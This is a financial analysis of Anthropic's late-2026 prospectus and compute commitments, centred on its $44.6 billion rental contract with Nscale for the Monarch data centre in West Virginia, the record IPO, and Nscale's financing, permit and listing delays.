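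Nscale could reduce the amount it has to raise in several ways. Anthropic could pay some of the rent in advance, or another company could buy the chips and lease them to Nscale, as happens with the Google chips that Anthropic uses. Nscale could also sell part of the project to a partner, as it did at Narvik, where Aker originally owned half. In each case, Nscale would have to share the profit or give up some of its future rent.

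## October and November 2026: what Anthropic's prospectus says it owes

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed its prospectus for a Nasdaq listing. The filing and its later amendments describe the August contract from the customer's side. Anthropic and Nscale both give the price as up to $44.6 billion, but Anthropic's account shows more clearly that the contract depends on Nscale raising the money to build.

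The Nscale contract makes up about 9 percent of the cloud computing that Anthropic has promised to buy. Anthropic's commitments of every kind came to about $895 billion by November, 55 times its revenue in the first half of 2026. Investors knew this when they bought its shares and still paid more than Anthropic had first asked.

### The Nscale contract in Anthropic's version

Nscale is one of many suppliers in the 335-page prospectus, according to Resvoll. The two companies' accounts of the contract differ mainly in emphasis.

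| Subject | Nscale's prospectus | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | up to about $44.6 billion | up to $44.6 billion |
| What the payments depend on | delivery of the capacity and steady service | Nscale's financing |
| Nscale's duty to raise money | no binding financing yet | "best efforts" to obtain it |
| Where the contract is counted | $103.4 billion of active and contracted value | $895.4 billion of commitments |

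In *英伟达支持的Nscale IPO前景获提振*, 杨 takes the first amount from Nscale's filing. Patience gives the second amount when discussing Anthropic's amended filing, and adds that it depends on financing Nscale has not yet found.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, the "best efforts" wording comes from the first amendment, which Anthropic filed on November 2. In American contracts the phrase normally obliges a company to try hard, but not to succeed. If Nscale approached every plausible lender and they all refused, it would probably have kept its promise. Anthropic could then leave, but it would struggle to claim damages for the lost capacity. If Nscale stopped looking for money because another tenant had offered a higher rent, Anthropic would have a much stronger claim.

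In the same amendment, Anthropic separately grouped about $213.8 billion of commitments that one side can already end, or that start only if a condition is met, such as the supplier securing financing, facilities or permits. The Nscale contract fits that description, so it probably belongs to this group and would make up about a fifth of it. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027, which is consistent with a building that opens late that year.

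The same $44.6 billion makes up 43 percent of Nscale's order book and is probably part of the least certain quarter of Anthropic's commitments. Both companies disclose the conditions, so neither is misleading anyone. But a reader who saw only Nscale's headline total could easily think the rent is more certain than Anthropic considers it.

Anthropic also warned that some suppliers rely on other companies' money or credit to buy chips. If they lost that support, it wrote, contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered." Repricing matters for Monarch because a supplier that can't borrow at the price it agreed may ask its customer to pay more, and a customer short of computing power may accept.

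Anthropic also disclosed that it will pay for fuel at some planned data centers that will burn gas on site, according to Global Data Center Hub. In certain power and data center arrangements, these costs have no cap. Those arrangements run for 20 years, which suggests they are for sites other than Monarch, though they could include it. Even if Anthropic pays for Monarch's fuel, the cost should be small compared with the rent.

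### Why the totals range from $475 billion to $895 billion

Within a few days of the filing, journalists and analysts had published several totals for what Anthropic owes. The totals differ because they include different things and because Anthropic kept signing contracts.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | fixed or minimum purchases, as of June 30, 2026 |
| $321.4 billion | leases signed but not yet begun, as of June 30 |
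| about $245 billion | minimum payments under agreements made or changed after June 30 |
| at least $475 billion | cloud computing from the main suppliers |
| up to $750 billion | the same, plus leases of chips |
| roughly $800 billion | all computing commitments, by one reader's count |
| $895.4 billion | commitments of every kind, in the first amendment |

The first three amounts come from the October filing, as reported by Global Data Center Hub. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported the next two, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimated the $800 billion. The last comes from Cape Fear Advisors.

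Anthropic signed the Nscale contract in August, so any total that stops at June 30 leaves it out, but Kahn's $475 billion figure includes it. At least $389.9 billion of that sum goes to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. Nscale and Lambda account for nearly all the rest.

The $750 billion figure is higher than the $475 billion one because it includes chips that Anthropic leases directly instead of using through a cloud service. The lower figure is reasonable for comparing cloud suppliers, but it understates what Anthropic has to pay.

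The total's later rise to $895.4 billion is harder to explain. The three amounts in the October filing add up to $832 billion, and Global Data Center Hub warns that they overlap, so the true sum is lower. At least $63 billion of the November total must therefore come from elsewhere, such as newer agreements or leases that had already begun.

Even the largest total may be incomplete. Anthropic also expects to use $125–150 billion of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but left this estimate out of its table of commitments.

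Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments grew almost fivefold from $54.6 billion, and its commitments under leases that had not yet begun grew more than sixfold from $50.2 billion. The best figure for everything Anthropic owes is $895.4 billion, because it is the most recent and the broadest. The $45 billion Nscale deal makes up 5 percent of that total.

### Why most of this is not yet debt

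A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. Most of the $895.4 billion is not on Anthropic's balance sheet, because its suppliers have not yet provided what it will be paying for.

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a service in the future. Under American accounting rules, a company normally records the cost as it receives the service. Until then, it describes the promise in the notes to its accounts. If Anthropic has agreed to buy $10 billion of cloud computing in 2028 and can't cancel the order, it will still show no debt for it in 2026.

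A lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet when the owner hands over the building or the chips. The tenant records the right to use them as an asset and the present value of the remaining rent as a debt. The present value is lower than the sum of the payments because most of them are years away. Anthropic's $321.4 billion of leases are due to begin between 2026 and 2028, so a large amount of debt will appear on its balance sheet over those years even if it signs nothing new.

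The August contract counts as a lease if it gives Anthropic control over particular machines, and as a service if Nscale only has to supply a certain amount of computing. Nscale reports nearly all its signed contracts as future revenue from services, which makes a service more likely. Monarch would then never appear as debt, whereas a lease would add about $33 billion by the time the whole building was in use, assuming an interest rate of 9 percent.

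Either way, Anthropic would owe Nscale the same rent on the same dates, so an investor who looks only at Anthropic's debt will underestimate its obligations. But treating all $895.4 billion as debt would overstate them, because Anthropic owes nothing to a supplier that never delivers, whereas a borrower has already received the money it must repay.

### What Monarch will cost each year

The rent at Monarch averages about $7.4 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and computing and infrastructure costs of $8.9 billion. Half a year's rent at Monarch, about $3.7 billion, would have taken 23 percent of that revenue and added 42 percent to those costs.

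Anthropic is growing so fast that these percentages were out of date within months. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion, more than in the previous two quarters together, and computing costs of $9.86 billion. Three months of Monarch's rent would equal 11 percent of that revenue and 19 percent of those costs. Anthropic could have afforded the building even at its size in late 2026, but it is unclear whether it can afford everything it has ordered at once.

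Kahn breaks down the first half differently, with $2.4 billion spent on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The $9.7 billion is larger than the whole computing bill, so it probably covers all research spending, including salaries. If the $2.4 billion is right, Anthropic used most of its computing to develop models and about a quarter to serve paying customers.

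### Long promises to suppliers, short ones from customers

The main criticism of Anthropic's finances is that it has promised to pay its suppliers for years, while its customers can leave almost at once. Kahn calls this a mismatch. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing regardless of how much its customers buy. About $13.1 billion of its revenue in the first half, or 80 percent, came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice.

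At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which is revenue under contract but not yet earned. That is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its purchase commitments alone were 25 times as large on the same date. Accounting rules let companies leave some short or usage-based contracts out of remaining performance obligations, so the comparison is a little unfair, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

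Anthropic could be hurt even if it kept its customers, because it warns in the prospectus that it may have to lower its prices. If it had charged 25 percent less in the third quarter and sold the same amount, its revenue would have fallen to about $12.7 billion, while its computing would still have cost $9.9 billion. Excluding $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, it would have lost about $2.8 billion instead of earning $1.4 billion. Lower prices would probably attract more use, but serving that use would take more computing.

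Price cuts are a realistic danger for Anthropic. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Lauricella in *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that Nvidia can offer free or cheap models because it earns its money from chips. This could push down the price of basic AI services, which would hurt Anthropic's finances. Anthropic's rent is supposed to pay for Nvidia's chips at Monarch.

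The conditions attached to the $213.8 billion give Anthropic only limited protection. The examples in the filing are all failures by a supplier, such as not raising the money. Conditions like these don't help if the supplier delivers but Anthropic has lost its customers. The other $681.6 billion, about three-quarters of the total, doesn't carry these conditions.

### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the commitments, and it expects its growth rate to decline. It argues that it has good reason to expect enough growth, and that ordering too little computing would also be a mistake.

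Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. The company orders computing 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and says it has underestimated its needs in the past. If it orders too little, it has to limit customers' usage, as it did in 2026, and it loses sales.

Many businesses also sell without long contracts. Supermarkets sign 20-year leases although no shopper has promised to come back. Shoppers' habits and a lack of better choices nearby protect them. Anthropic has some of the same protection where companies have built Claude into their daily work, but those companies can usually switch to a rival's model more easily than shoppers can move to another town, and OpenAI and Google are competing for the same customers.

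Anthropic's second reply is that it earns more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing. The quarterly figures support this for only one quarter.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.4 billion | $0.60 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
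| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 |

Several of these amounts were calculated from the totals and growth rates that Global Data Center Hub and Cape Fear Advisors took from the filings. The ratio improved quickly until the summer and then slipped. Anthropic blames the fall on short-term computing, which made up about half of its third-quarter computing bill and cost much more than capacity under long contracts.

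That explanation is plausible. Based on the price estimates for Monarch and SpaceX's Colossus 1, Anthropic will pay Nscale about a quarter less per GPU-hour than it pays for chips it can use immediately. If it had paid a quarter less for all its short-term computing, its third-quarter ratio would have been just under $2. So long contracts like the one with Nscale should improve the ratio if Anthropic uses the capacity, but would worsen it if the chips stood idle.

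The third reply is that Anthropic is moving its business customers to multi-year contracts, which offer a lower price per token in return for a minimum spend that the customer can't cancel. This addresses the criticism directly, but $10.8 billion is a small start. With the discounts, Anthropic also gives up some revenue to make the rest more secure.

### How much revenue the payments require

A rough test is to compare the scheduled payments with the revenue needed to cover them. In the third quarter, Anthropic's non-computing costs, again excluding the donation charges, were about a third of its revenue. If that share holds, two-thirds of revenue is left for computing, so Anthropic needs about $1.50 of revenue to break even on every dollar it spends on computing.

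The payments due soonest are the best documented. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It would need about $105 billion in revenue to cover that. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be $67.8 billion a year, so it would need to grow by about 18 percent every quarter. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter.

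Cape Fear Advisors projected Anthropic's revenue for the same 12 months under two assumptions. If revenue kept growing at the third-quarter rate, it would reach $193.6 billion, far more than Anthropic needs. If growth kept slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, revenue would reach $81.7 billion, about $15 billion less than Anthropic needs. Anthropic could easily cover that shortfall, because it had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

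The table of commitments shows $44.4 billion for 2028, which is too low to use on its own because it leaves out leases that have not begun. Subtracting the next 12 months' payments from the total leaves about $826 billion due after September 2027. Anthropic's contracts run from one to 20 years, and the reported totals don't show how much of this falls in 2028, so the estimates below assume that Anthropic pays it evenly over ten, eight or five years.

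| Payments in 2028 | Revenue needed to break even | Revenue needed at two dollars per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|
| $44 billion, in the table alone | $67 billion | $89 billion |
| $83 billion, if spread over ten years | $124 billion | $165 billion |
| $103 billion, if spread over eight years | $155 billion | $206 billion |
| $165 billion, if spread over five years | $248 billion | $330 billion |

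Broadcom's chip leases run for five years and some of the power contracts for 20, so the middle two rows seem the most realistic. On those assumptions, Anthropic's revenue must roughly double from its third-quarter rate by 2028, growing by about 40 to 55 percent a year. That is fast for a company of this size but much slower than Anthropic grew in 2026.

Rolfes mentioned a projection of up to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. At $200 billion, Anthropic could spend about $133 billion on computing and break even, which would cover every row except the last. If revenue were only $100 billion, it could afford just $67 billion and would have to draw on its savings or renegotiate with its suppliers.

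If none of the conditional capacity, including Monarch, arrived, the payments over eight years would fall from $103 billion a year to about $77 billion, though Anthropic would then have less computing to sell. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has ordered. The extra Google chips alone could add $31–38 billion a year from 2028.

The commitments therefore look affordable if Anthropic keeps growing at a moderate pace, but dangerous if it stops growing. Monarch's $7.4 billion a year would not change either conclusion.

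### The listing

Anthropic left the share price blank in October and again in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic would sell about 801 million of them, and existing shareholders would sell the other 24 million and keep the proceeds. At those prices, the sale would have raised between $58 billion and $64 billion.

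Demand was strong enough that Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on November 18, above its planned range, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). This valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including all shares that could be issued through options and similar rights. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

Anthropic also sold more shares than planned. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) puts the number at about 980 million. The banks running the sale had an option on up to 124 million extra shares, but that would have brought the total to only 949 million, so Anthropic must have enlarged the offering at the last moment. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. SpaceX had set the previous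 record of $75 billion in June.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The shares then lost about half of that gain and closed at just over $97. The same day, worries about AI pushed the main American stock indexes to their lowest levels in seven months.

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, over three times its revenue. Most of this was a paper loss on convertible notes, which rose in value as the company did. Mowshowitz attributed the $80 billion loss in the first half to these notes and calculated that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those months. In the third quarter, its operating loss was $567 million, including the donation charges.

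### How investors treated the commitments

The $895.4 billion total had been public for more than two weeks when Anthropic set its share price, so investors who paid $83 either believed the company could meet its commitments or accepted the risk that it couldn't. Some probably saw the commitments as an advantage, since a company can't sell computing it hasn't reserved. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that the investment bank Needham recommended the shares on the first day and set a price target of $150.

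The first day's price is still weak evidence that the commitments are safe. Anthropic sold only about 5 percent of the company, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could push the price up. It had set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). An observer quoted by CBS News attributed the price swings to "wildly different opinions" about how profitable Anthropic will become. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at TECHnalysis Research, called the listing "really just the beginning" of reassuring the market.

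Shareholders who think Anthropic is ordering too much computing will have little power to stop it. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust concerned with the company's public mission generally chooses most of the board.

Lenders were much more cautious about Anthropic's suppliers. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15 percent at the time of the listing, according to Patience, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default. That week Nvidia, led by interim chief executive Colette Kress, said its support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective". Its commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and working capacity. Nscale has neither at Monarch, so it can't count on an Nvidia guarantee to attract its first lender there.

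The listing made Anthropic a better tenant. If existing shareholders sold no more than planned, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees. That is enough to pay Monarch's rent for more than ten years, although many other suppliers have a claim on the same cash. A bank considering a loan for the building has less reason to worry that Anthropic will run out of money during the six-year contract, but it still has to decide whether Nscale can finish the building.

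## October to December 2026: a second building and progress on the first

On October 19, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was in talks to rent a second building at Monarch for about the same price as the first. The companies do not seem to have signed a contract by early December. By then Nscale had moved from preparing the site toward constructing the first building, but it apparently still lacked an air permit for the engines. It had also postponed the stock market listing it was counting on to help pay for the work.

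### The talks

The second building would supply another 460 megawatts of capacity with Vera Rubin chips, in a deal worth about $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's report, which Reuters summarized in KSL's *Anthropic, Nscale in talks for new $45 billion AI cloud computing deal*. Reuters' own source later gave the same price and capacity, as quoted in Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026). Neither company responded to Reuters at first, and Bloomberg's sources warned that the details could still change.

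Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic has a right of first refusal on the third building, so Nscale must offer it to Anthropic before renting it to anyone else. It is unclear which agreement grants this right or how long Anthropic would have to decide. The right lets Anthropic wait to see how much computing it needs, but it may make the building harder for Nscale to rent out, since another company could spend months negotiating a lease only for Anthropic to take the building.

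The talks seem not to have led to a contract by early December. Nscale's total contract value was $105.8 billion in its amended prospectus of November 12, only $2.4 billion more than at the end of August, so it cannot have included another $45 billion. A later signing would probably have become public quickly, because Nscale's shareholder Aker told the Oslo stock exchange about the first contract within about a day. On December 4, 东方财富网 described Nscale's obligations at Monarch and mentioned only the original $44.6 billion contract.

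| Building | Capacity | Value | Anthropic's position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 460 megawatts | up to $44.6 billion | signed, but dependent on financing and delivery |
| Second | about 460 megawatts | about $45 billion | in talks when last reported |
| Third | about 430 megawatts, if the total is still 1.35 gigawatts | not known | right of first refusal |

The first two buildings would together supply 920 megawatts, about two-thirds of the 1.35 gigawatts in Microsoft's abandoned letter of intent. The third would bring Anthropic's total to the full 1.35 gigawatts. Microsoft's letter covered all three buildings together without committing the company to any of them. Anthropic has signed for one and is considering the others separately.

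### What a second contract would change

Anthropic would get about 294,000 GPUs on one campus, if the second building holds as many as the first probably will. Having them close together matters most for training, when thousands of GPUs work on the same model and constantly exchange results. Fast links are much easier to build between neighboring buildings than between data centers in different states.

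The rent for both buildings would be about $15 billion a year, or 22 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic would also depend more heavily on one unfinished site. The same inexperienced developer would be responsible for both buildings, and both would need gas from the same pipelines, so a single problem could delay all 920 megawatts.

If the second contract has the same conditions as the first, Anthropic will owe no rent until Nscale delivers. That would explain why Anthropic might reserve a second building before Nscale has financed the first. The reported price includes no discount for renting twice as much, which suggests that Anthropic still expected computing to be scarce in 2028.

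The contract would raise Nscale's order book to about $151 billion. According to Reuters, the order book had already grown from $100 million to more than $103 billion in two and a half years. But Anthropic would account for about 59 percent of the new total, up from 42 percent, so Nscale would lose much of the protection it gained by adding a second large customer in August.

Nscale would also have to raise much more money. It needs at least $30 billion for the first building, more than a third of the $71 billion that the original planning documents estimated for all three. If the first building costs more because it includes pipelines and roads that the others will share, the second might cost only about $20 billion, and the rent could cover that and leave a good profit. If the first costs more because chip prices have risen, the second will probably cost about $30 billion too. After running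 costs and 9 percent interest, the $45 billion in rent would repay only about $25 billion of that. Nscale would need roughly $50–60 billion for the two buildings, and it had $3.6 billion in cash at the end of September.

A second contract might still help Nscale borrow for the first building. Lenders may find the power plant less risky if it serves two buildings, and a tenant that wants more space is unlikely to be trying to get out of its first contract. But Nscale needs financing more than it needs another contract, because it already has more signed contracts than it can pay to fulfill.

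### The first building in the autumn

In August, Cleanview had found no work under way on the buildings or the power plant. Jenkins (2026) reported in *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* that by September 20, about 15 months before the end of 2027, crews were about to move from site preparation to the buildings, and that Nscale's contractors were still hiring.

The most visible obstacle was the air permit, which was still pending in late November. Any draft permit has to go through a month of public comment, so Nscale was unlikely to get final approval before 2027 unless the state had already published a draft. Companies generally need an air permit before they install engines like these, though they can often start work on other parts of a site.

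Opposition continued in November, when the Sierra Club named Monarch as a likely major polluter. Meadows (2026), in *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*, replied that the claim left out important factors, including the project's possible benefits. Benefits such as jobs may matter to voters, but they do not change how much the engines would emit. *Data center construction continues despite local pushback* (Johnson, 2026) reports that elsewhere in the state, citizens' groups and local governments were demanding more oversight of data centers while state officials kept signing deals with developers. Local opposition therefore seems more likely to slow Monarch through the permit process than to stop it.

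Cole reported in *The Chestnut Grove Caught in the Middle* (2026) that a small grove of American chestnuts on the site also became a focus of protest. A fungal blight wiped out most of the species in the 20th century, and these trees, at a former state nursery, had shown some resistance to it. That autumn, social media posts claimed that bulldozers would destroy the grove after November 1. Nscale said it had never planned to cut the trees down, and the governor's office said they would be moved in late 2027. A forest pathologist warned that moving the trees would kill them within two to five years, according to *West Virginia Plans to Move Chestnut Grove* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Cole's article.

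The dispute probably does not threaten Anthropic's building, which is due to open in late 2027. If the trees can stay until then, the building must be somewhere else on the site.

The generators should not be the main constraint either, if Caterpillar keeps to its schedule. If deliveries began in September and continue at a steady pace, the 288 engines for the first building will arrive by about January 2027, and a delay of several months would still leave time to install them. It is unclear whether any have arrived, or whether the state has approved the gas pipelines they need.

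Nscale does not need the chips until the building has power and cooling, but it has to order and pay for them well before the opening. Because the chips are most of the cost, it will probably have to secure most of its financing by mid-2027.

Nscale had not publicly given up the late 2027 date. Reports in early December repeated its older target of delivering up to 2 gigawatts at Monarch by the first half of 2028. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) describes the 2 gigawatts as computing capacity, but the figure is more likely the generators' output, because all three buildings together would use only 1.35 gigawatts.

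Nscale could still open part of the building in late 2027, since it plans to deliver the capacity in stages. To deliver all 460 megawatts by then, it would need the permit, the gas and the money with almost no further delay. The full building therefore seems more likely to open in 2028.

### Delays in England and Norway

Nscale's record elsewhere is another reason to doubt the schedule. It announced its data center in Loughton, northeast of London, in September 2025. The site was to start with 50 megawatts of AI computing and could grow to 90. Nscale first expected to open it in 2026, then delayed the opening to 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. The grid connection then slipped to the 2030s, and Microsoft withdrew. Nscale says it is still committed to the site, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn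 Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

Monarch is off-grid, so it has different risks, such as the pipelines and the air permit. Loughton is more useful as an example of how a customer reacts to delay. Microsoft left about 13 months after the announcement, once the wait had grown to several years. Anthropic might be more patient with a delay of a few months, particularly if computing is still scarce.

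The direct loss at Loughton was modest. The site's 23,040 GPUs would have brought in about $2.7 billion over five years at the roughly $2.70 per GPU-hour that Microsoft seems to pay at Narvik, which is less than 3 percent of Nscale's order book. The Energy Mag warned that further delays could also lead to financial penalties if Nscale had promised customers a delivery date. It is not known whether Microsoft's exit led to any penalties.

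东方财富网 also cites construction problems in Norway as a reason for Nscale's postponed listing, but gives no details. The growth in Nscale's active contracts shows that it put more capacity into service elsewhere that autumn. Its problems therefore vary by site, but it has not yet shown that it can complete a project as large as Monarch on time.

### The postponed listing

Nscale applied in September to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the symbol NSCL and was reportedly seeking a valuation of $35 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York*. Later reports put the target at about $30 billion.

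Investors offered much less. In October a group of them suggested $16–19 billion, partly because Firmus, the Australian data center developer, had failed to complete its own listing, according to 李. Nscale was still answering questions from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and had not begun its roadshow, the series of meetings at which a company presents its shares to investors. (The Reuters story on the second building says that investors wanted *Anthropic* to lower its valuation, which is probably a mistake for Nscale.)

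The suggested range was only 10 to 30 percent above the $14.6 billion at which investors had valued Nscale in March, even though the company had since signed its largest contract and doubled its order book. Investors evidently added little to their valuation for the rent Anthropic had promised, either because they doubted that Nscale could finish the building or because they expected most of the rent to go to lenders and chip suppliers.

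Investors were also growing more cautious about companies like Nscale that borrow to build data centers. In mid-October, CoreWeave's shares slumped over worries about its $50 billion of debt and set off a wider fall in AI shares, according to Reuters. CoreWeave and Nebius both fell sharply again in November and were still far below their earlier highs in early December. Anthropic's successful listing that month showed that investors would still buy AI shares.

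On November 10, *The Telegraph* reported that Nscale's executives were considering delaying its listing until 2027, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026)). Nscale still filed its amended prospectus two days later. By December 3 it had postponed the listing to 2027, according to people familiar with the matter. They expected the listing in the first quarter, most likely in March, though the date could still change. Nscale had not set a price for its shares.

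Nscale's existing shareholders have a strong reason to wait for a higher price. If Nscale sold $3 billion of new shares and its $3.36 billion of convertible notes turned into shares at a 15 percent discount, the new investors and noteholders would own about 23 percent of the company at a $30 billion valuation. At $17.5 billion, the middle of the suggested range, they would own about 40 percent.

But waiting is risky because Anthropic can leave if Nscale does not raise the money. The people who described the postponement said that a listing would also make it easier for Nscale to borrow, so the delay could hold up loans as well as the $3 billion from the shares.

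Nscale can borrow for Monarch before it lists, as it did for its sites in Texas and North Carolina, but without the listing it has less of its own money to add to the loans. If it waits until March to raise that money, it will have about nine months to arrange the loans, buy the chips and install them by the end of 2027.
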